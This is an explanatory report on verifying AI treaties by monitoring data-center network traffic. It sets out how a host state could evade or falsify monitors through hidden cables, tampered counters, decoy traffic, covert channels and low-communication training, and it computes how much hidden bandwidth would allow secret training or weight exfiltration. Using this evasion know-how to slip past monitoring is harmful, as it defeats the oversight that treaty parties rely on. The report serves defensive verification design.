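# How a host state could evade or falsify treaty network monitoring in AI data centers, and which capture points resist it

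## What treaty monitors would record, and how a host could defeat them

States that sign an agreement to limit AI will want to verify that the other parties comply. They could use inspections, satellite images, staff interviews, and instruments in the data centers that house AI chips. No AI treaty with such provisions exists, only proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven call for on-site inspectors, and four call for instruments outside the chips that measure what the chips are doing. Network monitoring uses instruments of this kind to record the data that passes over a data center's cables, or at least its volume, so that an outside party can compare the record with what the owner reported.

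Network monitoring depends on the size of modern AI models. Training a leading model takes far more work than one chip can do, so thousands of chips share it and exchange intermediate results, which creates network traffic. Instructions and answers passing in and out of the building create traffic too.

Three long reports supply most of the framework. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes network taps one of six largely independent layers of verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) outlines a scheme that combines purpose-built verification hardware inside data centers with a separate data center that both sides check and that is used for confidential analysis. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) focuses more on limiting traffic than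 on reading it. In its example, 128 chips have fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text of inference (the ordinary use of a finished model), but not the much larger data exchanges that training requires.

In all such schemes, the inspected state first declares which models its chips trained or ran, with what code and on what data. Baker and colleagues divide the checking of these declarations into four questions: whether the declared uses are described accurately, whether they comply with the rules, whether the known data centers also did something undeclared, and whether the state has undeclared chips elsewhere. Network records help mainly with the third question and also with the first. They can't help with the fourth, because a monitor in one building records nothing about another. A cheating state will exploit the weakest of these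 checks, so Baker and colleagues take the regime's overall chance of detecting a violation to be roughly that of its weakest part.

### The host, the verifier and the covert adversary

The host, which many sources call the "prover", is the inspected state together with the operators under it, who own the data center. The verifier is the party that checks compliance and relies on the monitoring records. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes the worst case, in which a government acts together with all its domestic companies. On that assumption, the verifier cannot use a cloud company's statements to check its government's. Scher and Thiergart also expect evasion attempts from well-resourced states. The host also has time to build a replica of the monitoring equipment, rehearse attacks on it in private and use only those that worked.

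The host also has reason to distrust the verifier, which may be a rival government that would like to steal the host's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Cankaya's design therefore leaves the data with the host. A monitor on the cable computes a hash commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the content of a stretch of traffic without revealing it, and the verifier receives only the fingerprints. The verifier later picks some of them at random, and the host must feed the matching data into an isolated computing environment. That environment reruns the declared computation, a step called replay, to check whether it produces the recorded traffic. If the data is missing or does not match its fingerprint, the host fails the check. A replay that gives a different result is less conclusive, because either a false declaration or a technical fault can cause it.

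These designs are meant to counter a covert adversary, a party that cheats only where it expects to get away with it. The term comes from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, considers business, political and diplomatic settings, where parties can't be presumed honest but have something to lose if they are caught. Under its definition, the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, a number between 0 and 1 called the deterrence factor. An attempt may still succeed, but the designers of a protocol can set ε to suit the stakes.

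Cankaya applies this to treaties. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the probability of being caught, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. A secret training run lasting months would have to evade the monitors every day, and the verifier needs to catch it only once. One confirmed violation can bring sanctions or export controls, or lead the other parties to abandon their own restraint.

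The argument is weaker in a data center than in a cryptographic protocol, though. Aumann and Lindell require that the protocol accuse a party only if that party did cheat, but a hash mismatch can have innocent causes. Cankaya names a cosmic ray flipping a bit and an error in the evaluation software, so a host that can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear. A state that expects a decisive advantage from secret AI work may also accept a considerable risk of exposure.

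Where the verifier checks a random sample, it can calculate the chance of detection. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the probability P of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In an example from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), 3,200 checks find misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% probability. For a given fraction of false records, the number of checks needed does not depend on total traffic, so sampling remains practical in a huge facility. But a violation of fixed size is a smaller fraction of a larger facility's traffic, and a fraction one-tenth as large requires about ten times as many checks. The calculation also assumes that the host cannot predict the sample, that checking a false record exposes it, and, most problematically, that the secret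 traffic is in the records at all.

### From the chip to the edge of the building

AI data centers use accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia; Google makes its own, called TPUs. A server typically holds about eight accelerators, a rack is a cabinet of servers, and racks are grouped into pods. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) uses the example of a commercial pod with 32 servers and 256 GPUs. Many pods make up a cluster, which connects to outside networks through a few fibres at the edge of the building.

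Four networks run through this hierarchy.

| Network | What it joins | What crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| North-south | The data center and the outside world | Users' prompts, the model's answers, administrators' commands, training scripts, diagnostics |
| Storage fabric | Computing machines and stored files | Training data, model weights on their way to the chips, checkpoints (saved states of a model in training) |
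| Scale-out fabric | Servers, racks and pods of accelerators | Gradients (the corrections that copies of a model share in training) and intermediate results of inference |
| Scale-up domain | A group of accelerators that work almost as one machine | Partial results of a single model divided among several chips |

North-south traffic has the smallest volume and is the easiest to interpret, since it contains both requests and responses. Storage fabric traffic shows which models and datasets the machines load. Scale-out fabric traffic consists of raw numbers, which reveal very little unless the reader knows what computation produced them. But a single captured block of gradients is large enough to be practically unique, so replaying the declared computations can show which one produced it, or that none did. The scale-up domain uses a much faster direct interconnect, such as Nvidia's NVLink,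 and often runs over copper instead of fibre.

The storage, scale-out and scale-up networks all carry east-west traffic, which moves between machines inside the building. North-south traffic, which enters or leaves the building, must pass through every level of the network up to the edge, but a message between two machines inside can turn back at the lowest switch that joins them. A monitor between pods therefore misses traffic that stays inside a pod, and one between racks misses traffic that stays inside a rack. How much this matters depends on the size of the group below the monitor. Nvidia's NVL72 system joins 72 GPUs in one rack by copper. Google's TPU pods can exceed 9,000 chips, and Cankaya observes in the note on taps that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one pod without crossing a tap between pods.

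Real data centers are messier than the table shows. Some operators run storage and ordinary Ethernet traffic through the same switches, others keep them apart, and there is usually another network for managing the equipment. Large fabrics also contain many parallel paths so that work continues when a link fails. In a design that OpenAI describes, each network interface can connect to eight switches in eight separate networks, and two tiers of switches are enough to join about 131,000 GPUs. A verifier who taps the obvious route between two machines therefore learns little about the other routes.

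### Capture points and who controls them

A capture point is a place in the network where a device records traffic, or measurements of it, for the verifier. Capture points differ in how much they record and, more importantly, in whose equipment the verifier has to trust.

The simplest record is a counter, a running total of bytes or packets that a switch or network card reports about itself. Accelerators have counters too. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which draws on a RAND analysis, Nvidia's H100 already counts its traffic over NVLink and over PCIe, the connection between the chip and the rest of the server. The host controls the device, its firmware (the built-in software that runs it) and any program that passes the totals on. Port mirroring, a switch function that copies traffic to a monitoring port, provides content as well as totals, but the host runs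 the switch software that controls the copying.

A passive optical tap is a glass splitter that sends part of a fibre's light to a monitor without changing the data. It does not work on copper. The splitter has no software to corrupt, and both sides can inspect it. The verifier supplies the receiver on the monitoring branch. An active tap is a device in the line that receives traffic, records it and sends it on, and it can alter timing or rewrite addressing fields. The verifier would normally provide it, and the host would use its own splitters to watch the tap's inputs and outputs. An edge gateway applies the same principle at the boundary between the data center and the outside world. In the version by Cankaya and colleagues, the host and verifier trust different components, and each can check the other's.

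A prototype in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) shows the difference in control. Sarbakysh and Moskvin installed a small monitoring program on two servers to export the network counters, then looked for a level of traffic that separated training from inference. Under their protocol, the host installs the verifier's program and attests that it covers every link between the servers and that nobody has tampered with the figures. A verifier facing a hostile state would doubt both statements. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that security hardware in the host's machines could back up the attestation, but the verifier would then have to trust that hardware.

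### Five evasions

A host that wanted to defeat the monitors would have five broad options.

A host could keep traffic away from capture points by using hidden cables or other physical connections unknown to the verifier. It could falsify device reports, for instance by altering a switch's firmware to undercount its traffic. It could send decoy traffic that resembles permitted work and either disguises the real activity or contains a hidden message. It could reroute data over known cables along a path without a tap. It could also move communication into scale-up domains, where chips exchange data below the level that any monitor covers.

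Cankaya's list of threats to network taps includes many of the same attacks. A host could bypass observation, manipulate what the taps send out, compromise the taps themselves or use covert channels. If the host corrupts a tap during manufacture or after installation, the verifier's own equipment can send false reports. A covert channel carries information in a way that the monitoring does not count or cannot interpret, such as in the pauses between packets or in spare fields in a packet's header.

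No capture point resists all five. A passive tap takes light directly from the fibre, so it doesn't depend on what the host's switches report, but a cable that bypasses the tap defeats it completely. Good counters would record decoy traffic accurately but wouldn't show that it was a decoy. An edge gateway can inspect everything that leaves by the official exit, but it can't detect how the chips inside divided their work.

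Unlike the other methods, moving traffic into scale-up domains need not involve tampering. Manufacturers are enlarging these domains for ordinary commercial reasons, and a host could buy the equipment openly and declare every piece. Low-communication training makes monitoring harder still, because groups of chips exchange updates rarely instead of at every step, and most of the traffic stays within each group. The best-known method, DiLoCo, began as a way to train models over slow connections.

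### Instructions in, computation, results out

Cankaya describes three steps a host must complete to run a secret workload. The host must get instructions to the chips, have the chips do the work without leaving a detectable sign, and bring the results out. The attempt fails if any step fails, so getting past one monitor is not enough.

The first step is hard to prevent. Users may send a model any text or images, so the verifier cannot specify in advance what legitimate input looks like, and any of it could contain instructions. Whether monitors can detect the second step depends largely on the violation. An undeclared model has to travel past the monitors on the storage fabric before the chips can run it. A declared model used for a forbidden purpose is already loaded, which is why Cankaya's system overview treats covert use of an approved model as the most difficult violation to detect.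 Large-scale training spread over many pods would normally show up on the scale-out fabric, but work confined to one scale-up domain might not show up anywhere.

The verifier is in a stronger position at the third step, because what leaves the building should follow from what entered it and from the models and data the host has declared. A replay can predict the answer to a recorded prompt, and any output it cannot account for needs an explanation. Some of that output will be innocent, such as temperature readings, but because no replay can reproduce these readings, they could also hide a message. Cankaya concludes that perfect capture and screening at the edge would, in theory, make every other tap unnecessary. Cankaya and colleagues base their gateway on this reasoning, but say that it does not directly prevent a covert computation, only the removal of its results.

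Edge monitoring is well suited to catching a host that serves a forbidden model to thousands of people, because the host must send a steady stream of answers out of the building and hide it for as long as the service lasts. A secret training run is harder to catch this way because it yields a single file of weights, which has to leave only once, possibly on a storage drive. A patient host might even leave the file where it is until the treaty lapses. Edge monitoring therefore depends in this case on guards who control what people carry out, and on other evidence that the training took place. Cankaya's physical assumptions do include continuous monitoring of who enters the data center and which devices they handle.

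### The state of the evidence

Nobody has tested any of these arrangements against a state, and most conclusions about them come from design studies, in which specialists reason about equipment that does not yet exist in the required form. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and they expect technical monitoring to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-center computation as unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think most of the mechanisms in their survey need years of research, but add that physical access for inspectors can often substitute for missing technology. The three reports broadly agree, but they are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage co-wrote two of them and Aaron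 Scher co-wrote a different pair.

Cankaya describes his or her own estimates of how much data a host could smuggle past an edge monitor as informed guesses, made without data on what real AI clusters send. Prototypes are few and small. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used four GPUs in two servers, with no NVLink, and read the counters every 15 seconds. Their experiment shows what accurate counters can distinguish, but not what happens when the host falsifies them. They also mention physical tap prototypes by the organisations Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026.

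The German stock exchange uses dozens of capture devices to record traders' traffic with precise timestamps, which shows that complete recording at high speed is practical. But the exchange chooses and runs its own monitoring system, while a treaty verifier would work in a building the host controls. The precedent from arms control is less encouraging. Cankaya's system overview describes three decades of attempts to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, which succeeded only for extremely simple chips. This is partly why recent designs rely on glass splitters and cross-checks instead of a processor that both sides must trust.

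Governments also have to believe that a monitoring system works. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a high perceived chance of subversion could undermine mutual verification even if nobody has found a working attack. States might then demand full visibility into each other's workloads or, as a last resort, switch off the chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the power is off.

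## Setting how much hidden communication is tolerable

Nobody can seal a data center completely. Power cables, cooling pipes and stray radio emissions all leak some information, and ordinary traffic has room for a few hidden bits. A verifier who insisted on zero leakage would fail every site, so the verifier has to decide in advance how much hidden communication would let the host do something the treaty forbids. Every later check depends on that figure. It determines, for example, whether the verifier can search only for undeclared optical fibres, which can carry hundreds of billions of bits per second, or must also search for signals that leak through a power cable at a few thousand.

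The main argument for tolerating some hidden communication is the cost of preventing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) that the equipment needed to hold hidden channels to a few kilobits per second would cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored cluster. The estimate rests on a three-week survey of the literature and covers only materials. Guards and destructive inspections would cost extra, and taking apart ten racks could ruin tens of millions of dollars of hardware.

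Proposals set two easily confused kinds of limit: a cap, which restricts all traffic on a link, declared or not, and a leak budget, which covers only the traffic that monitors miss or cannot interpret. If the verifier caps a link at 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) but never looks at the content, the host can use the full 1 MB/s for secret communication. Sources also switch between bytes and bits (1 MB/s is 8 Mbit/s).

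A host might need hidden communication to train one model across several groups of chips, to move model weights across the boundary, or to get answers from secret inference. Training requires the groups to exchange updates in both directions, repeatedly, for months. Weights need to cross only once, in either direction. Secret inference must send out answers continually, but they contain little data. A delay that would cripple one of these uses can therefore barely affect another. Scher and Thiergart point out that a ten-hour transfer may be slow enough to discourage training across groups, but a security system that let a thief take the weights in ten hours would have failed.

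### Updates between groups of chips

The most common way to divide a training run is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different data. After every step, the groups average their gradients so the copies stay identical.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin use DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, as their example. At two bytes per parameter, one set of updates is 1.342 terabytes, and they take ten seconds as a reasonable length for a step. A single 400 Gbit/s link, standard in AI data centers, carries 50 gigabytes per second, so it needs about 27 seconds to send one set. An ordinary training run, which exchanges updates at every step, would therefore spend 27 seconds waiting for every 10 seconds of work. If the groups exchange updates only once every 500 steps, as some DiLoCo runs do, they work for 5,000 seconds between exchanges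 and lose about 0.5% of their time, so one overlooked fibre is enough for them to train together.

At 1 MB/s, a single exchange takes about 15 days. At 5 kbit/s, within the range MIRI would tolerate, it takes about 68 years.

These figures assume that the link runs at full speed in both directions, that the host does not compress the updates, and that the chips stop working during an exchange. Real training software often keeps computing while data is in transit, and a determined host would compress the updates. Large groups also have many links, so if the verifier missed ten, the host could exchange data ten times as fast. The calculation leaves out the loss of quality from infrequent exchanges, which hurts the host. Ten seconds per step is a rough figure that depends on the number of chips in each group.

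Scher and Thiergart want the verifier to slow such a run roughly a hundredfold. One way to judge that target is to compare the run with a single group working alone. If a host joins 100 groups and each works at a hundredth of its normal speed, the host gains nothing over one group. With 1,000 groups, the host would still work ten times as fast as one group, if the method worked at that scale. The necessary slowdown therefore depends on how many groups the host has as well as on the speed of the link.

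### Weights and answers

A model with 70 billion parameters occupies 70 GB at one byte per parameter, and MIRI calculates that transferring it at 5 kbit/s would take over three years. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress the weights to about one bit per parameter and repair the damage by retraining afterwards. At that size, the same model would take a little over five months to transfer. A leak of 5 kbit/s also amounts to about 20 GB a year, so a treaty meant to last a decade needs a limit on the total as well as on the rate. MIRI also mentions periodic memory wipes as a defence, which would destroy a partly transferred model before the host could run it.

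Secret inference needs even less bandwidth. Cankaya considers a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produces about 100 million tokens per second (a token is a word or a piece of one). Smuggling out 0.1% of that output, at 16 to 32 bits per token, takes 1.6–3.2 Mbit/s, and smuggling out 0.01% takes 160–320 kbit/s. Cankaya calls this threat model somewhat arbitrary, and the result depends mostly on the percentage chosen. A state would need megabits per second to secretly serve a forbidden model to a large part of its economy, but not to obtain one weapon design. At 5 kbit/s and 16 bits per token, a 10,000-token document can be sent out in 32 seconds.

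MIRI describes such rates as "borderline useless" for covert distributed inference. That seems right for a mass service, but about 300 tokens per second would be enough for a small team of weapons designers. A practical limit on volume can't prevent this use, so the verifier has to rely on other evidence, such as checks on the declared models and their inputs.

The table shows what each speed would allow, without compression.

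| Speed | One exchange of updates, 671 billion parameters | Moving a 70-billion-parameter model | Answers, in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | 27 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 25 billion |
| 1 MB/s | 15 days | 19 hours | 500,000 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 4 months | 6.5 days | 62,500 |
| 5 kbit/s | 68 years | 3.5 years | about 300 |

A limit of 1 MB/s looks strict for training, but it is enough to copy a substantial model out overnight or to carry five times the secret output in Cankaya's 0.1% example. A treaty that forbids all three activities needs a separate limit for each, and the strictest should apply to any path that leaves the building.

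### Fixed Sets and interconnect limits

Between groups of chips, where training is the main worry, a looser limit may be enough, because training needs much more traffic than inference. Kulp and colleagues suggested in 2024 that manufacturers could build chips in a "Fixed Set", a small group with fast links to one another but no easy way to connect to other chips. Scher and Thiergart adapted this idea to existing chips, using special network equipment to slow each group's outside connection, and cameras and inspections to confirm that nobody has changed the equipment. This requires no new chips, but inspectors need access to the building, and a state that left the treaty could replace the equipment.

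Their worked example uses Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, in pods of 128 GPUs. Each training step lasts about 6.2 seconds and requires transferring 812 GB in each direction, or 131 GB/s. The same pod takes in about 85 kilobytes per second (kB/s) when reading users' prompts at full speed. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

Scher and Thiergart then allow for better methods, assuming that a host could make each exchange a hundred times smaller and a hundred times less frequent. This lowers the required bandwidth to 13.1 MB/s. To slow even that run about a hundredfold, they propose a cap of 1 Mbit/s (125 kB/s), which is only about 1.5 times what honest inference needs. They present the figure as an illustration and expect that setting real limits will require data from AI developers.

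A host could also divide the model by layers, so that each pod handles a few and passes intermediate results to the next. This is called pipeline parallelism, and it sends less data than exchanging gradients. Scher and Thiergart consider a hypothetical model that suits this method well because it is very deep and narrow. They find that a 125 kB/s link could pass 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. The Llama training run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

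A strict cap also slows legitimate work. Loading the Llama model through a 1 Mbit/s connection would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that opens a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A host could try to use that opening to exchange updates. But at ten seconds per step, the groups would take more than 17,000 steps between openings, compared with at most a few hundred between exchanges in typical DiLoCo runs. Loading a model also requires only incoming data, so equipment that opened only in that direction would block the outgoing half of an exchange.

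No cap on outside connections affects training that fits inside a single group.

### The interconnect-limit experiment

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this approach on two rented servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, joined by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. As examples of forbidden work, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller Mixtral model, which activates only part of its network for each token. For permitted work, they ran a 70-billion-parameter language model, an image generator and a video generator. To imitate a host trying to avoid detection, they trained the Llama model again with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps.

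Sarbakysh and Moskvin averaged the monitor's 15-second readings over five minutes. Ordinary training produced 2–3 GB/s between the servers, more than 100,000 times the roughly 10 kB/s produced by text inference. They set one alarm for sustained traffic above 1 MB/s and another for more than 2 GB in an hour. Image generation came closest to the limit, with peaks of about 700 kB/s. The hourly alarm is stricter because it corresponds to an average of about 0.56 MB/s, so an hour of uninterrupted image generation at peak rate would set it off.

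DiLoCo cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The link was idle for long stretches and then carried bursts of 150–200 MB/s, which the alarm flagged easily. A burst between two samples could escape the first alarm, but its bytes would still appear in the hourly total. Such a burst could not escape a hard cap enforced by the equipment.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that plain DiLoCo is not enough to hide a training run behind a 1 MB/s threshold. One exchange for an 8-billion-parameter model is about 16 GB, eight times the hourly allowance. But they ran only a basic version, so even if the host does not falsify the monitor's readings, the finding may not apply to newer methods that compress updates heavily.

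Production systems could also have more legitimate traffic than this test did. Large inference services often use one pod to read prompts and another to write the answers, and transfer intermediate results quickly between them. MIRI therefore treats a pair of pods as the smallest inference unit in many efficient designs. A 1 MB/s cap between the two would cripple an honest service, so the verifier would have to draw the boundary around both or require each pod to do both jobs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that, even without such transfers, 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1 would exchange about 1.4 MB/s with their users, slightly more than the threshold from their experiment.

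They did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Most of that work is inference, with comparatively little conventional training. They also left out LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so its updates are much smaller. Both methods could improve an existing model considerably while sending far less between groups than the runs that set off the alarms. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a system that reduces communication further by sending only selected parts of each update for a 7-billion-parameter model, where DiLoCo would send four bytes for every parameter. A treaty that bans only very large pretraining runs (the initial, most expensive stage of training) could perhaps accept this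 gap, but one that also restricts the improvement of existing models could not.

### Low-communication training in 2025 and 2026

The thresholds depend on how little communication a large training run needs, and researchers have been reducing that amount quickly. In the largest demonstration on the public internet, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They trained for 20 minutes (30 steps), then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter run from 2024, needed 8.3 minutes per exchange.

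The improvement comes mostly from compression. The software divides each update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest from each, rounded to two bits. It keeps the remainder and adds it to the next update, so small changes accumulate until they are large enough to send. Including the bits that mark each value's position, an update takes about 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times less than a full update at 32 bits and 73 times less than one at 16 bits.

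The model performed reasonably well despite the slow links. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much data in a conventional cluster. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the model scored 80.6%, against 84.3% for Llama 2. The training data and methods differed, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of slow links. Llama 2 also dates from 2023 and is a weak standard for frontier work.

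The connection speeds published by Lidin and colleagues may be wrong. They give limits of 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. At those speeds, uploading one compressed update of about 2 GB would take roughly 145 seconds, twice the reported length of the whole exchange, and downloading the other participants' updates would take about nine minutes. The numbers fit if the limits were in megabytes per second instead of megabits. A verifier who set a threshold from the printed speeds could therefore overestimate the method's efficiency by a factor of eight.

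Google researchers have shown that infrequent exchanges can work with little loss for smaller models. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) matched conventional training on models of up to 9 billion parameters with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2–5 Gbit/s, which is still at least 250 times the 1 MB/s threshold.

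This system divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one at every step, so its traffic is steadier than the bursts in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment. An alarm triggered only by bursts might miss it, so the verifier needs to track total volume. The groups of AI chips also send their updates to a central program that runs on ordinary processors, so a verifier that watched only direct connections between the groups would miss the most important link.

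The limits of compression depend on the method. When Douillard and colleagues rounded every value in an update from 16 bits to 4, a standard measure of error rose by 0.09%. At 2 bits it rose by 32%, and at 1 bit by 83%. The Covenant method goes much lower on average because it sends few values and carries the rest forward. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) puts the practical limit for a single compression method at about 64-fold without harm to training, but adds that most methods can be combined with less frequent exchanges. It lists a loss of no more than 1% for DiLoCo at intervals of up to 500 steps.

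*SPICE* (2026) introduces a method whose training speed barely changes as the connection falls from 10 to 1 Gbit/s. This newest result is less direct evidence, because even 1 Gbit/s is 125 times the 1 MB/s threshold.

### How much margin remains

None of these runs worked within 1 MB/s, but combining their methods would bring a host much closer to that limit. The Covenant compression would shrink one exchange for the 671-billion-parameter model from 1.342 TB to about 18 GB, which takes five hours to send at 1 MB/s instead of 15 days. If groups exchanged updates every 30 steps, as in the Covenant run, they would train for five minutes and then wait five hours, slowing training about sixtyfold. If the same compression also worked with 500 steps between exchanges, the slowdown would be less than fivefold.

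Nobody has shown that combination on a model of this size, and Lidin and colleagues note that even INTELLECT-1's 100-step intervals reduced performance. Two groups slowed nearly fivefold would still accomplish less than one group working alone. Adding more groups would help only if the host could keep the incoming traffic down. In the Covenant run, every participant downloaded everyone else's updates, so the volume grew with the number of participants. A central server could merge the updates first, but the merged version would contain more distinct values and need further compression.

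The 1 Mbit/s cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest would allow more hidden communication. Under the same assumptions, which favor the host, it would slow training about thirtyfold. At 5 kbit/s, an exchange would take 11 months, and no published method comes close to making such slow exchanges useful for a model of this size.

An update for a smaller model, such as the 8-billion-parameter one in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, would be only about 220 MB if compressed in the same way, well within their hourly allowance of 2 GB. Monitoring with their thresholds can therefore reliably detect only training runs above a certain size, and the treaty has to say which sizes matter.

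A simulation in Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives a separate check on the larger runs. It models a developer who hides chips at many small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and connects them over the internet. The developer aims to complete a training run of 10^25 arithmetic operations, about half the estimated total for GPT-4, within two years. The necessary hardware costs about $31 million at 100 Mbit/s per site, $119 million at 30 Mbit/s, and $2.79 billion at 10 Mbit/s. As bandwidth falls, the cost begins to rise steeply just above 8 Mbit/s (1 MB/s), which supports a threshold in that region.

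The agreement is encouraging but far from conclusive. Rahman multiplies several estimated losses, including those from long intervals, compression and separate copies drifting apart. Drift usually causes the largest loss and can leave as little as 15% of the computing effort useful. Most of these estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, so the simulation extrapolates to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Pods inside a data center could also be much larger than the hidden sites, and Rahman finds that larger groups reduce the cost of big runs. A host that already owned the chips would also avoid the expense of buying them.

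Rahman considers bandwidth limits ineffective against hidden sites, because the developer can just order a faster internet connection. That objection does not apply to a declared data center where inspectors control the equipment on each link, but a cap there would do nothing about undeclared sites.

The cap should also depend on the computing power inside each group. The eight-GPU participants in the Covenant run took about 40 seconds per step, whereas the 128-GPU pods in Scher and Thiergart's example took about six. A slower group has more time to send its updates before the next exchange, so it can use a slower link. A cap that suits a large pod could therefore be too high for a single server, although the host would need many more servers and would waste more computation as their copies of the model drifted apart.

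A 1 MB/s cap written into the treaty would soon need amending. The treaty could instead specify how much the cap must slow training and have a technical body recalculate the cap as training methods improve. If training came to need less communication than honest inference, no cap on volume could separate the two, and the verifier would have to examine the contents of the traffic.

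## Finding undeclared cables and other unmonitored physical paths

A tap records only the fibre it sits on. If the host lays an untapped cable beside a tapped one, the new cable's traffic never enters the record, and no check that relies on the record can detect it. The hash commitments still match because the host did send the traffic that the taps recorded. Replays also succeed, as long as the host keeps the tapped links busy with declared work. Adding more taps to the known fibres would not expose the hidden traffic.

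Most designs assume that undeclared physical paths have already been ruled out. Cankaya's note on taps requires that no traffic bypass them, but treats physically containing the data center as a separate engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues assume that physical monitoring leaves their gateway as the only way for data to leave the building, but do not work out how to ensure this. Baker and colleagues suggest inspections, cameras, barriers and sensors, but give no procedure for combining them.

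The search is much easier at the edge of the building than inside it. Cankaya estimates that the users of a 200,000-GPU data center generate about 600 Gbit/s of traffic, which two standard 400 Gbit/s links could carry. Even a hundred times that traffic would need only about 150 links, and inspectors could account for each one. Inside, a pod of 256 GPUs has about 256 fast fibres just to reach other pods. The same data center therefore has about 200,000 of these fibres, and missing even one could allow a secret training run.

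### Reconciling the wiring with a declared plan

The search starts with a wiring plan from the host. The plan should list every port on every switch, network card and storage machine, both ends of each cable, and any patch panels (boards of sockets where technicians join cables) in between. In the Nvidia reference design that Cankaya uses, each link runs through two patch panels, so an inspector tracing it has four plug-in points to check. The plan should also cover power cables, coolant pipes and the separate network for managing equipment, because data can travel over all of them.

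A host may regard this layout as a trade secret. It could give the verifier a hash commitment to the whole plan and reveal only the parts that inspectors select. The commitment would still stop the host from rewriting the plan after learning which parts they had chosen.

Inspectors then count the transceivers, the modules that convert between electrical signals and light. An optical link needs one at each end, so the number in use should be twice the number of declared optical links, and each transceiver should sit in a declared port. Inspectors can use purchase records and serial numbers to count spares in the storeroom as well. The host's switches can list the devices directly connected to them, but inspectors should treat these lists only as hints, because the host controls the software that produces them.

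Empty ports need as much attention as full ones, since a technician could plug a cable into one after the inspectors leave. The verifier can ask the host to remove unused network cards, then block and seal the remaining empty ports. Cankaya's system overview does not rely on seals alone to defend against tampering, so inspectors should also recheck the sealed ports.

Next, inspectors open a random sample of racks without warning. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short notice and random timing, and describes a procedure in which inspectors name individual chips by their identifiers and the operator must give access to them. Inspectors could pick ports and cables in the same way. But anyone can unplug a fibre in seconds, so notice must be very short, and cameras must already cover the racks when inspectors announce their choice.

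Between visits, the verifier has to notice any change to the wiring. Scher and Thiergart propose that both sides monitor the gates where equipment enters and leaves, and cite the START nuclear treaty's rules on continuous monitoring as earlier work. They think this could be ready in under two years. They also want inspectors to have access to cameras inside the data center or, more likely, to install their own. These cameras would focus on the chips, so the verifier would also need a view of the cable trays and the backs of the racks to catch a new cable.

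The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses cameras designed to resist tampering, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says these are not commercially available. The paper suggests an ordinary security camera with a built-in security chip instead, although the published documents do not show whether the camera stamps its images with time and place.

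Repairs make physical surveillance harder. Using figures from Meta's training of Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a 200,000-GPU data center has about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Many of these will bring a technician to a rack, who could use the visit to add an unmonitored connection. The verifier needs a log of these visits to compare with the camera footage, and inspectors should probably check recently repaired racks more often than others.

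| Check | What it catches | What it misses | How a problem shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring plan | Contradictions in the host's account | A path the host left out consistently | A cable with only one declared end |
| Count of ports and transceivers | Ordinary undeclared links, extra network cards | Transmitters inside other equipment | A transceiver that belongs to no declared link |
| Spare ports | Links that someone adds between visits | Ports behind a casing | A broken seal, or light from an "empty" port |
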